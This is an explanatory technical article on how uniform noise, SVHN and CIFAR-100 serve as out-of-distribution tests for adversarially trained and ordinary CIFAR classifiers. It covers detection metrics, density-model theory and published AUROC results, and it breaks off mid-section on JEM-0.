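# Uniform Noise, SVHN and CIFAR-100 as Out-of-Distribution Tests for Adversarially Trained CIFAR Classifiers

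## What an out-of-distribution test of a CIFAR classifier measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of a classifier's classes. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, assigns every image to one of ten classes, such as airplane, bird, dog or truck. It does this even when the image shows an apple, a house number or random coloured dots. To catch such inputs, engineers also compute a detection score and set aside any image whose score is too low.

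Researchers test a detection score by mixing images from the dataset used for training (in-distribution data) with images from elsewhere (OOD data, or outliers) and measuring how well the score separates the two. Three sources of outliers are common for CIFAR classifiers: random noise, photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and whichever of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the classifier was not trained on. A classifier can do well on one source and badly on another. This matters particularly for classifiers that have undergone adversarial training, which protects against small malicious changes to an image and was not designed to handle outliers.

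### The score

For an image $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ real numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, called logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

There is no entry for "none of these", and the numbers sum to one for static just as they do for a dog.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score from this output, the largest of the $K$ numbers, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as a baseline that later methods still struggled to beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP to compare images,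 not as a literal probability that the classifier was right. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave Gaussian random noise an average confidence of 91%, but real digits tended to score higher. A detector built on MSP therefore needs a threshold, accepting images that score above it and flagging the rest.

### AUROC and FPR95

The usual summary of a detection score avoids choosing a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random outlier. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it, for a score $s$, as

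$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}_{s(x) > s(z)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}_{s(x) = s(z)}\right]$$

where $x$ is an in-distribution image, $z$ is an outlier, and a tie counts half. A value of 100% means perfect separation and 50% is chance. Below 50%, outliers usually score higher than the images the classifier trained for.

Suppose three in-distribution images score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and three outliers score 0.95, 0.55 and 0.30. The 0.99 is higher than all three outlier scores, and the 0.90 and 0.60 are each higher than two. Of the nine ways to pair an in-distribution image with an outlier, the in-distribution image scores higher in seven, so the AUROC is about 78%.

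Suppose a second classifier scores the same images, in the same order, at 0.999, 0.997 and 0.996 against 0.998, 0.995 and 0.994. Its confidence is close to 1 on every image, including the outliers, and its AUROC is still seven ninths. More generally, Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC on every possible pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. So a high AUROC does not imply low confidence on outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-100 classifier had an average confidence of 77% on Gaussian noise, and MSP still reached an AUROC of 88%.

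FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) use this definition in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. The first example has only three in-distribution images, so a detector can't accept exactly 95% of them, but the same method works with a threshold that accepts all three. That threshold has to be just under 0.60, and the detector then also accepts one in three outliers.

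Some papers reverse this convention. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the example, catching all three outliers means flagging every image that scores up to 0.95, including two of the three in-distribution images. FPR95 is therefore 67% under this convention, compared with 33% under the other. AUROC is the same under both, which makes it safer to compare across papers.

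AUROC and FPR95 can also rank the same tests differently. Liang and colleagues ran MSP on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100. MSP's AUROC was 84.1% against uniform noise and 82.0% against cropped photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of everyday objects, so the noise was slightly easier by that measure. But its FPR95 was 98.2% on the noise and 66.6% on the photographs. Nearly all the noise images scored above the lowest-scoring 5% of CIFAR-100 test images, so the detector missed them at the working threshold. The AUROC was still high because they scored below most of the other test images.

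### What adversarial training constrains

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. Adversarial training prepares the classifier for such alterations by producing them during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as a min-max problem, which for a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ reads

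$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for a training image with label $y$, $\delta$ for the alteration, and $L$ for the loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The inner problem is an attack that seeks the alteration within the radius that raises the loss most. In practice, projected gradient descent takes a few small steps in the direction of higher loss and moves the image back inside the radius whenever a step leaves it. The outer problem is ordinary training on the altered images. The norm determines how the alteration is measured. An $l_\infty$ radius caps the change to each colour value separately, while an $l_2$ radius caps the Euclidean length of the whole alteration. *Adversarial Robustness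 on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) trains CIFAR classifiers with $l_2$ radii of 0.25 and 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

The adversarial training objective trains the classifier to predict the correct label for images within $\varepsilon$ of a training image. It has no term for other images and does not reward low confidence.

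Random noise lies far outside that region. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 colour values (32 by 32 pixels, three colours each). If each value of a noise image is uniform on $[0,1]$, its expected squared difference from the matching value of any fixed photograph is at least 1/12, the variance of the uniform distribution. The expected squared distance over the whole image is therefore at least 256, so the typical distance is 16 or more, which is at least thirty-two times the larger of the two radii. The network's behaviour at such a distance is a by-product of training. Training a classifier to ignore small disturbances could make it respond less strongly to strange inputs, or could extend its confidence further in every direction, and the objective is compatible with both. Augustin and colleagues observe that adversarially trained classifiers, like ordinary ones, make overconfident predictions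 on outliers.

### The images

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes to CIFAR-10's ten, so it has a tenth as many examples per class and is harder to classify. The two datasets share no classes, but many of their classes are closely related. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100.

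SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds colour photographs of house numbers in ten classes, the digits 0 to 9. Its images are also 32 by 32 pixels, so they fit a CIFAR classifier without resizing. The outliers usually come from the test set, which has 26,032 images. The training set has 73,257 images, or 604,388 with a large supplement that some papers include.

Liang and colleagues generate 10,000 uniform noise images by drawing each red, green and blue value of every pixel independently from the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$. The result is fine coloured static in which neighbouring pixels are unrelated. Papers often include Gaussian noise as well. For that, Liang and colleagues draw each value from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then clip it to $[0,1]$. The variance is so large that about 62% of the values end up at exactly 0 or 1, which makes the static much harsher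 than uniform noise.

Smoothed noise is meant to look more like a photograph than uniform noise does. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) generate half of their images uniformly at random and make the other half by shuffling the pixels of training photographs. They blur all the images with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is between 1.0 and 2.5, which makes neighbouring pixels correlated. Blurring lowers the contrast, so they then rescale each image to the full range of pixel values. The resulting images have soft patches of colour, as photographs do, but show no object.

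### How noise and SVHN joined the test list

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their CIFAR classifiers on readily available outliers, photographs of scenes and Gaussian noise, and used uniform noise only for the digit classifier. Liang and colleagues added uniform noise to the CIFAR tests, but not SVHN, in the June 2017 paper that introduced ODIN. ODIN is a post-hoc detector, meaning that it computes its score from a trained classifier without retraining it. It rescales the logits and perturbs the input slightly before taking the MSP.

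*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, November 2017) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to be unsure about SVHN training images and then tested on SVHN test images. Its AUROC on SVHN rose from 46.6% to 99.9%, but on Tiny ImageNet, which it had not seen, AUROC fell from 39.6% to 31.8%. An excellent result on SVHN could therefore show little about how well a classifier detects other out-of-distribution images.

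Testing CIFAR-10 classifiers against SVHN became common regardless. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the pair as their main worked example, where a score based on distances between the network's internal features reached 99.1% and MSP reached 89.9%. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) drew more attention to the pair by showing that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, which estimate how probable an image is, can rate SVHN's house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 photographs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich then tested on both SVHN and the other CIFAR dataset. They moved uniform noise to the validation data, which they used to choose their settings, and kept other kinds of noise for the test. By 2019, testing on both SVHN and noise was routine. *Detecting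 Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019), for example, reports SVHN, uniform noise and Gaussian noise in adjacent rows.

The noise results already disagree in these early papers. For MSP on CIFAR-10 against Gaussian noise, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 97%, and Liang and colleagues report 97.5% and 99.5% on two networks. The 2017 paper by Lee and colleagues uses the same noise recipe as Liang and colleagues but reports 10.2%, which means that a noise image received a higher confidence score than a CIFAR-10 image about nine times in ten. Their network was an older design with about 80% accuracy, compared with 96% for the best of Liang's, and it also did poorly on natural outliers, though much less so. None of these networks was adversarially trained. Ordinary classifiers can therefore also fail badly on noise, and a fair test of adversarial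 training has to hold the rest of the network fixed.

### Near and far outliers, and two kinds of shift

Researchers now sort outliers by how closely they resemble the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark suite, classifies CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because they also show specific objects. It classifies SVHN as far-OOD, along with handwritten digits, textures and scenes. Papers such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still use this division. The suite's outlier datasets for CIFAR include no synthetic noise, which Bitterwolf and colleagues would also call far.

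A second distinction is between semantic shift, where the classes are new, and covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images look different. An apple is an example of semantic shift for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which should reject it. A blurry photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift, and the classifier should still label it a dog. Researchers call the ability to classify correctly under covariate shift OOD robustness or OOD generalisation, and measure it by accuracy. Despite the name, it differs from detecting outliers, and also from adversarial robustness, which concerns worst-case changes within a small radius. A detector that reacts to blur may do harm by flagging dogs that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on both kinds of shift at once and found the combination a serious challenge for every current method.

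CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 mainly in its classes. SVHN also differs in its colours, textures and layout, while uniform noise has no classes and does not look like a photograph. A score that separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN may therefore be responding to the unfamiliar classes or only to the unfamiliar appearance, and the AUROC does not show which.

Zhang and colleagues also use "easy" as another word for "far", which implies that detectors should do better on far datasets than on near ones. In the 2018 results of Hendrycks and colleagues, this held for MSP on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with an AUROC of 91.8% against SVHN and 87.9% against CIFAR-100. On their CIFAR-100 classifier the order reversed, with AUROCs of 75.4% against CIFAR-10, 71.4% against SVHN, and 64.7% against Gaussian noise.

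## What theory says about separating images from uniform noise

Uniform noise is provably the easiest outlier for detectors that estimate a probability density over images. This density is high where training images are common and low where they are rare, and the detectors flag any input with a low density. There is no such guarantee for a classifier's softmax confidence, so a classifier can fail a test that a density model passes almost automatically.

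### Density as a noise detector

Suppose CIFAR photographs and uniform noise images arrive in a mixture, with $\lambda$ noise images for every photograph, and a discriminator (a two-way classifier) has to tell them apart. Let $p(x)$ be the density of the photographs on the cube $[0,1]^{3072}$, which contains every possible image of CIFAR's size. Uniform noise has density 1 everywhere in this cube. By Bayes' rule, the best possible discriminator gives an image $x$ the following probability of being a photograph:

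$$d(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+\lambda}$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that $d$ and $p$ are equivalent scores, meaning that they rank all inputs in the same order. The function $t/(t+\lambda)$ has the positive derivative $\lambda/(t+\lambda)^2$, so $d$ is a strictly increasing function of $p$. The two scores therefore have the same AUROC and FPR95 against any outliers. With $\lambda = 1$, for instance, densities of 0.1, 3 and 3,000 become probabilities of about 0.09, 0.75 and 0.9997.

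The same argument works for outliers with any density $q(x)$ that is positive throughout the cube. The best discriminator between photographs and those outliers ranks inputs by the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. Using the density $p(x)$ alone as a detection score therefore amounts to choosing uniform noise as the outlier distribution.

A density model can hardly fail this test. Any density $m$ on the cube integrates to 1, so by Jensen's inequality its average logarithm on uniform noise is at most zero:

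$$\int \log m(x)\,dx \;\le\; \log \int m(x)\,dx = 0$$

If a density model fits photographs better than the uniform density does, its average log-density on them is above zero, so photographs must score higher than noise on average. A classifier's softmax probabilities, by contrast, sum to one over the classes for each image, not over all images, so the classifier can be confident on every dog and also on every noise image.

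### What a perfect noise score leaves open

The exact optimum $d$ would rank every input as the true density does, including apples and house numbers. A trained discriminator can separate photographs from noise without being close to that optimum. Its training examples are all CIFAR photographs or uniform noise, and the chance that the noise produces anything like an apple is practically zero. Any function that is high on the photographs and low on the noise therefore has almost no loss, whatever values it gives other natural images. Bitterwolf and colleagues see no reason to expect such a discriminator to be informative about those other images.

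They also note that their equivalence applies to optimal scores. Training can approach the optimum arbitrarily slowly, with biases that differ between methods. To see how much this matters, they trained several models on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images and compared AUROCs. Two of them score an image by its likelihood, the density that the model assigns to it. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from the ones before it, while a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses and reconstructs the image. A third score, likelihood regret, modifies the VAE's likelihood. The fourth comes from a discriminator trained to tell CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise.

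| Score | Uniform noise | Smoothed noise | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Classroom photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ likelihood | 100.0 | 77.9 | 7.1 | 53.0 | 89.0 |
| VAE likelihood | 100.0 | 91.7 | 21.0 | 51.3 | 83.0 |
| VAE likelihood regret | 94.1 | 14.8 | 87.4 | 53.0 | 35.7 |
| Noise discriminator | 100.0 | 47.1 | 71.2 | 47.3 | 34.7 |

In theory, the two likelihood models and the discriminator estimate the same ranking. All three separate uniform noise from images perfectly, but their AUROC on SVHN ranges from 7% to 71%. The discriminator's loss fell almost to zero within a few passes through the training data, but blurring the noise reduced its AUROC to about chance. Likelihood regret was the worst of the four methods on uniform noise and the best on SVHN.

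Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute these differences to random fluctuation, since neither kind of training controls what happens on other natural images. Random fluctuation can't fully explain the SVHN results, because both likelihood models perform far below chance there and many other experiments have found the same.

### Why house numbers outscore photographs

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* reports the effect in detail for Glow, a normalising flow, which is an invertible network whose likelihood can be computed exactly. The paper measures likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.46 bits on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on SVHN. The figure was 15.77 for random inputs and 0.59 for a plain grey image. PixelCNN and a VAE also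 assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, and averaging five Glow models barely changed the gap.

These figures show why a noise discriminator has so little to learn from. A uniform density over 256 colour levels takes 8 bits per value, so an image that takes $b$ bits per value has a density of $2^{3072(8-b)}$ relative to uniform noise. This is about $2^{13{,}900}$ for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph and $2^{17{,}200}$ for a typical house number. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula for $d$ gives both images a probability that differs from 1 by less than one part in $2^{13{,}000}$. No computer would register the difference in the training loss. The AUROC against SVHN nevertheless depends on which image has the higher probability, and here the house number does.

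Recent papers have found the same result. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC below 10% for a CIFAR-10 flow against SVHN, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) also finds higher likelihoods for SVHN.

The explanation is less settled. The 2018 paper pointed to variance. SVHN's colour values have roughly the same averages as CIFAR-10's but spread less widely, so its images sit nearer the centre of the distribution, where a simple density is highest. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) tested this by adding very faint Gaussian noise to SVHN. The noise raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but it lowered SVHN's likelihood below CIFAR-10's. Variance alone therefore can't explain the effect.

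Lu and colleagues argue that density models generally assign higher density to simpler images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of model and compared the rankings with how well each image compresses as a JPEG. The rank correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.76 for a diffusion model. Glow produced a similar ranking even after training on a single, complicated photograph, so the pattern does not simply reflect what is common in the training data. DINOv2 did not follow the pattern on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to enlarging the small images for that model.

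Kim and Yoon express a similar idea through entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. They start from an identity due to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For photographs with distribution $P$, outliers with distribution $Q$ and a model density $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log m] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log m] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,m) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,m) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits a distribution. For the detector to work, the left side should be positive. When the outliers have much lower entropy than the photographs, the last two terms can make the left side negative even for a model that fits the photographs well. Uniform noise has the highest entropy of any distribution on the cube, so it is the most favourable outlier possible in terms of entropy. SVHN has low entropy because its backgrounds are smooth. A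 score that mostly measures simplicity will therefore do very well on noise and worse than chance on SVHN.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even a perfect density does not determine which images are outliers, because the ranking depends on the coordinates used to record the data. Storing the square of each colour value $u$ instead of $u$ itself preserves the information in the images, but the change-of-variables formula divides the density by $2u$ for every value, so dark images move up the ranking. Noise that was uniform in the old coordinates is also no longer uniform in the new ones. Treating uniform pixel noise as the reference is therefore a choice that does not follow from anything about the objects in the photographs.

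### When a classifier learns to reject noise

A classifier can also learn from noise directly. Outlier exposure trains it to spread its probability evenly over the classes whenever it sees an image from an auxiliary set of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the confidence that this training would produce at its optimum. With $K$ classes, and $c(x)$ for the largest class probability among photographs that look like $x$, it is

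$$\frac{1}{K} + d(x)\left(c(x) - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

If the outliers are noise, $d$ is the noise discriminator from before. When a trained network confidently classifies an image of an apple as a photograph, $d$ is close to 1 and the expression reduces to $c(x)$, the confidence of an ordinary classifier. Training on noise would then not lower the classifier's confidence on apples.

Hein and colleagues ran a close variant of this experiment, training a CIFAR-10 classifier to have low confidence on smoothed noise. Its AUROC against such noise rose from 82.7% to 100%. Against CIFAR-100, whose images are near outliers, it barely changed, going from 85.6% to 85.0%, but against SVHN it rose from 85.0% to 97.8%. Training on noise can therefore improve detection of some natural outliers, at least when the noise is smoothed, but the theory did not predict which ones.

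Energy-based models show a similar split without any training on outliers. These networks output a single number for each image, which defines an unnormalised density. In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) trained them on CIFAR-10 in three ways and measured average precision, a metric related to AUROC. Two of the three models scored 100% on noise, but only about 61% and 37% on SVHN.

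### Distance from the training images

Adversarial training does not directly constrain confidence on noise, because training radii in the $l_2$ norm run only from about 0.25 to 1.0, and a noise image is typically at an $l_2$ distance of 16 or more from any photograph, as calculated earlier. This distance varies little. For example, nearly all noise images are between 15.5 and 16.5 away from a plain mid-grey image.

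Training almost certainly never reaches uniform noise images by accident. A ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions has a volume of about $10^{-3466}$, so even with a ball around each of CIFAR's 50,000 training images, the chance that a noise image lands inside any of them is below $10^{-3400}$.

Noise is only slightly farther from a CIFAR-10 photograph than other photographs are. The pixel variances that Lu and colleagues report imply that a random CIFAR-10 photograph is about 21 from a noise image, 20 from another CIFAR-10 photograph and 19 from a house number. All three distances are many radii, so the classifier's behaviour on new photographs, as on noise, depends on how it generalises. With photographs, though, it can use edges, textures and shapes that it met in training, which noise lacks.

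### One statistic that gives noise away

The most obvious difference is in neighbouring pixels. For two independent values $u$ and $v$, each uniform on $[0,1]$, the mean absolute difference is

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 |u-v|\,du\,dv = \frac{1}{3}$$

A 32-by-32 colour image has 2,976 pairs of horizontal neighbours within its three colour channels. The statistic is an average over all these pairs, so it is almost the same for every noise image, with a standard deviation of about 0.005.

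Photographs are much smoother than uniform noise. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) relies on this when it penalises differences between neighbouring pixels to keep altered images looking natural. As a rough estimate, if neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, CIFAR-10's pixel variance of 0.0626 gives a mean absolute difference of at most $\sqrt{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.0626}$, or about 0.11, a third of the value for noise. A detector that computes only this average and flags anything above 0.3 would catch practically all uniform noise without using any information about the image classes.

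Smoothing the noise removes the shortcut, because the Gaussian blur described earlier gives neighbouring values a correlation of roughly 0.78 to 0.96. This may be why the noise discriminator of Bitterwolf and colleagues dropped to chance on smoothed noise, although they did not test which features it used. Simple pixel statistics can also separate some natural datasets, but this has to be tested empirically.

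### ReLU networks far from the data

Most CIFAR classifiers are ReLU networks, built from linear operations and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Hein and colleagues prove that such networks become overconfident far from the data. Under a mild condition, when almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, the network's confidence in some class tends to 1.

The proof rests on geometry. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each one every logit is a linear function plus a constant. The inputs $\alpha x$ form a straight ray. The ray can't leave a convex region and come back, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region for good. There the logits have the form

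$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ holds the slopes for class $k$ and $a_k$ is a constant. The mild condition is that no two classes have identical slopes in a region. One class then almost always has the largest $v_k^\top x$, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$. With two classes and a lead of $0.5\alpha$, confidence is 62% at $\alpha = 1$ and over 99% at $\alpha = 10$. Dividing all logits by a fixed temperature, as ODIN does, only postpones this.

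The theorem also covers adversarially trained networks, since adversarial training changes the weights but not the architecture. It does not cover radial basis function networks, whose response fades with distance from stored training points. Hein and colleagues prove that these networks assign nearly equal probability to every class far from those points. Elflein and colleagues saw a related effect in energy-based models, where putting more weight on classifying labelled images made the density grow faster with distance from the data and made artificial outliers such as noise harder to detect.

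The theorem describes what happens as $\alpha$ grows without limit, but the noise test uses $\alpha = 1$. Noise images can barely be scaled up from there, because their values already fill the allowed range. The largest of 3,072 uniform values is typically about 0.9997, so multiplying a noise image by more than about 1.0003 typically pushes at least one value out of range.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, and they measured how much scaling was needed. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, uniform noise had to be multiplied by a median factor of 8.1 before confidence reached 99.9%. When they moved the out-of-range values back to the nearest allowed value, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images, so overconfident predictions also exist within the pixel range. But at a factor of 8.1, every value above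 about 0.12 becomes exactly 1. Nearly 88% of the colour values are then at their maximum, which makes the image mostly white with scattered coloured specks, very different from uniform noise. A classifier's confidence on the unscaled noise depends on its learned weights and has to be measured.

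## How robust and ordinary CIFAR models score on noise, SVHN and CIFAR-100

In 2020, Augustin and colleagues compared nine CIFAR-10 classifiers on uniform noise, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and three other sets of outliers, using MSP as the detection score. One adversarially trained model scored an AUROC of 46.1% on the noise, slightly worse than chance, while an ordinary model scored 95.0%. On CIFAR-100, the two models' AUROCs differed by only seven points.

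### The nine classifiers

Augustin and colleagues trained seven of the nine themselves. The objectives of all seven are special cases of one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon_i} L\big(y, \hat p(x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_2 \le \varepsilon_o} L\big(u, \hat p(z+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is adversarial training on CIFAR-10 images $x$ with labels $y$, as before. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, applies to outliers $z$. The target $u$ for outliers is the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes, so the loss on an outlier is $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log \hat p_k$. With ten classes, this loss is smallest, at about 2.30, when every class gets 10%. If one class gets 91% and the other nine get 1% each, the loss is about 4.15. The second maximum is an attack that searches within radius $\varepsilon_o$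 of the outlier for an image whose prediction is as far from uniform as possible.

With both radii above zero, the formula is RATIO (Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution), the method that the paper proposes. Setting $\varepsilon_i = 0$ gives ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), which perturbs the outliers and leaves the CIFAR-10 images alone:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(y, \hat p(x))\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_2 \le \varepsilon_o} L\big(u, \hat p(z+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

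Setting $\varepsilon_o = 0$ as well gives outlier exposure. Dropping the second term leaves adversarial training (AT) if $\varepsilon_i$ is positive and ordinary training if it is zero.

Hein and colleagues introduced ACET in the same paper as their theorem on ReLU networks, and used smoothed noise as the training outliers. Augustin and colleagues used photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images instead, so none of the seven models was trained on noise images. The outlier radius was 1.0 for both ACET and RATIO. The radius on CIFAR-10 images was 0.25 or 0.5 and appears in the model's name, as in AT0.5 or RATIO-0.25.

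Augustin and colleagues trained six of the seven models on the ResNet50 architecture for 220 passes through the data. For these six, they used aggressive data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images while preserving their labels. It combined AutoAugment, a learned set of distortions, with Cutout, which blanks out a patch of the image. They trained the seventh model, ACET, on the smaller ResNet18 for 100 passes, because training it on ResNet50 repeatedly produced a classifier with about 10% confidence on every CIFAR-10 test image.

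The other two classifiers were existing models. M0.5, from a public library that Mądry's group maintains, was adversarially trained with radius 0.5. JEM-0 is an energy-based model that is somewhat robust to small perturbations without adversarial training.

Before computing scores, Augustin and colleagues divided each model's logits by a temperature chosen to match its confidence to its accuracy. They report that this had only a minor effect on AUROC.

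### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and AUROC against three of the six outlier sets, all in percent.

| Model | Radius on CIFAR-10 images | Outliers in training | Accuracy | Uniform noise | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | no | 96.2 | 95.0 | 96.8 | 91.6 |
| Outlier exposure | none | yes | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 91.4 |
| ACET | none | yes, perturbed | 94.1 | 99.9 | 93.6 | 90.4 |
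| M0.5 | 0.5 | no | 90.8 | 46.1 | 91.9 | 84.3 |
| AT0.5 | 0.5 | no | 90.8 | 83.2 | 93.5 | 85.3 |
| AT0.25 | 0.25 | no | 94.0 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 89.1 |
| JEM-0 | none | no | 92.8 | 11.8 | 89.3 | 87.6 |
| RATIO-0.5 | 0.5 | yes, perturbed | 91.1 | 99.9 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| RATIO-0.25 | 0.25 | yes, perturbed | 93.5 | 99.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |

These figures are for unmodified outliers. The paper also reports results for attacked outliers, which differ considerably. The nine models' scores span 88 points on noise, but only 10 on SVHN and 7 on CIFAR-100.

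The plain model, AT0.25 and AT0.5 share a network, an augmentation scheme and a schedule, so comparing them is the fairest way to see the effect of adversarial training. At radius 0.25, AUROC fell by 0.4 points on noise, 1.5 on SVHN and 2.5 on CIFAR-100, so testing only on noise would have made adversarial training look harmless. At radius 0.5, the drops grew to 11.8 points on noise, 3.3 on SVHN and 6.3 on CIFAR-100.

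### Same radius, different noise score

M0.5 and AT0.5 have almost the same accuracy. Both label 90.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and under attack with radius 0.5 they label 69.3% and 70.4% correctly, respectively. Their AUROCs differ by 37 points on uniform noise, but by only 1.6 points on SVHN and about one point on each of CIFAR-100, photographs of classrooms, ImageNet photographs of other objects, and smoothed noise.

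Most of this gap must come from the models' confidence on the noise, because their confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs is so similar. After calibration, each model's average confidence on CIFAR-10 test images is within three points of its accuracy, and the two models are equally accurate. Averaged over the six outlier sets, confidence was 62.7% for M0.5 and 55.8% for AT0.5. If the two models were equally confident on the five sets where their AUROCs nearly agree, M0.5 would have to be about 41 points more confident on uniform noise to produce that difference.

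Augustin and colleagues note that M0.5 does worse than the plain model even on unmodified outliers, and that their more aggressive augmentation partly corrects this. Augmentation is a reasonable explanation, but they did not isolate its effect. M0.5 was trained with another group's code, and AT0.5 also uses a different attack, which maximises the difference between the highest wrong-class logit and the correct-class logit instead of the cross-entropy.

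A similar gap appeared with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with one loss term for accuracy on clean images and another that penalises changes in the prediction under attack. A TRADES model trained with the method's published settings had an average AUROC of 81.8% over the six outlier sets, while one trained with the settings used for AT0.5 had 88.8%. M0.5 and AT0.5 had almost the same averages, 81.8% and 88.9%. The details of training therefore matter as much here as the choice between standard adversarial training and TRADES. But the second TRADES model was also nearly five points more accurate, and it is unclear how much of the gap is due to noise because there are no separate figures for it.

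The noise test may also magnify small differences between models. The calculations on distances and neighbouring pixels showed that uniform noise images are statistically almost identical, so a network may well give them all nearly the same confidence $t$. The AUROC is then the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a confidence above $t$. Classifiers give most test images a confidence near 100%. If $t$ is also in that range, a slight change in it can move it above or below the scores of thousands of test images, which changes the AUROC sharply. SVHN and CIFAR-100 images vary much more, so their scores spread out and the AUROC changes more gradually. Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 result, a high AUROC and a very high FPR95 on the same noise, fits this account.

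If this is right, ten thousand noise images provide little more evidence than one, and retraining the same model with a different random seed could change its noise score a lot. Augustin and colleagues report one trained model per method, so how much the score would change is unknown.

### JEM-0 and the choice of score

The lowest noise score in the table, 11.8%, belongs to JEM-0. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, introduced the design. They use the logits of an ordinary classifier twice, once in the softmax to obtain class probabilities and once to define an unnormalised density over images:

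$$p(x) \propto \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

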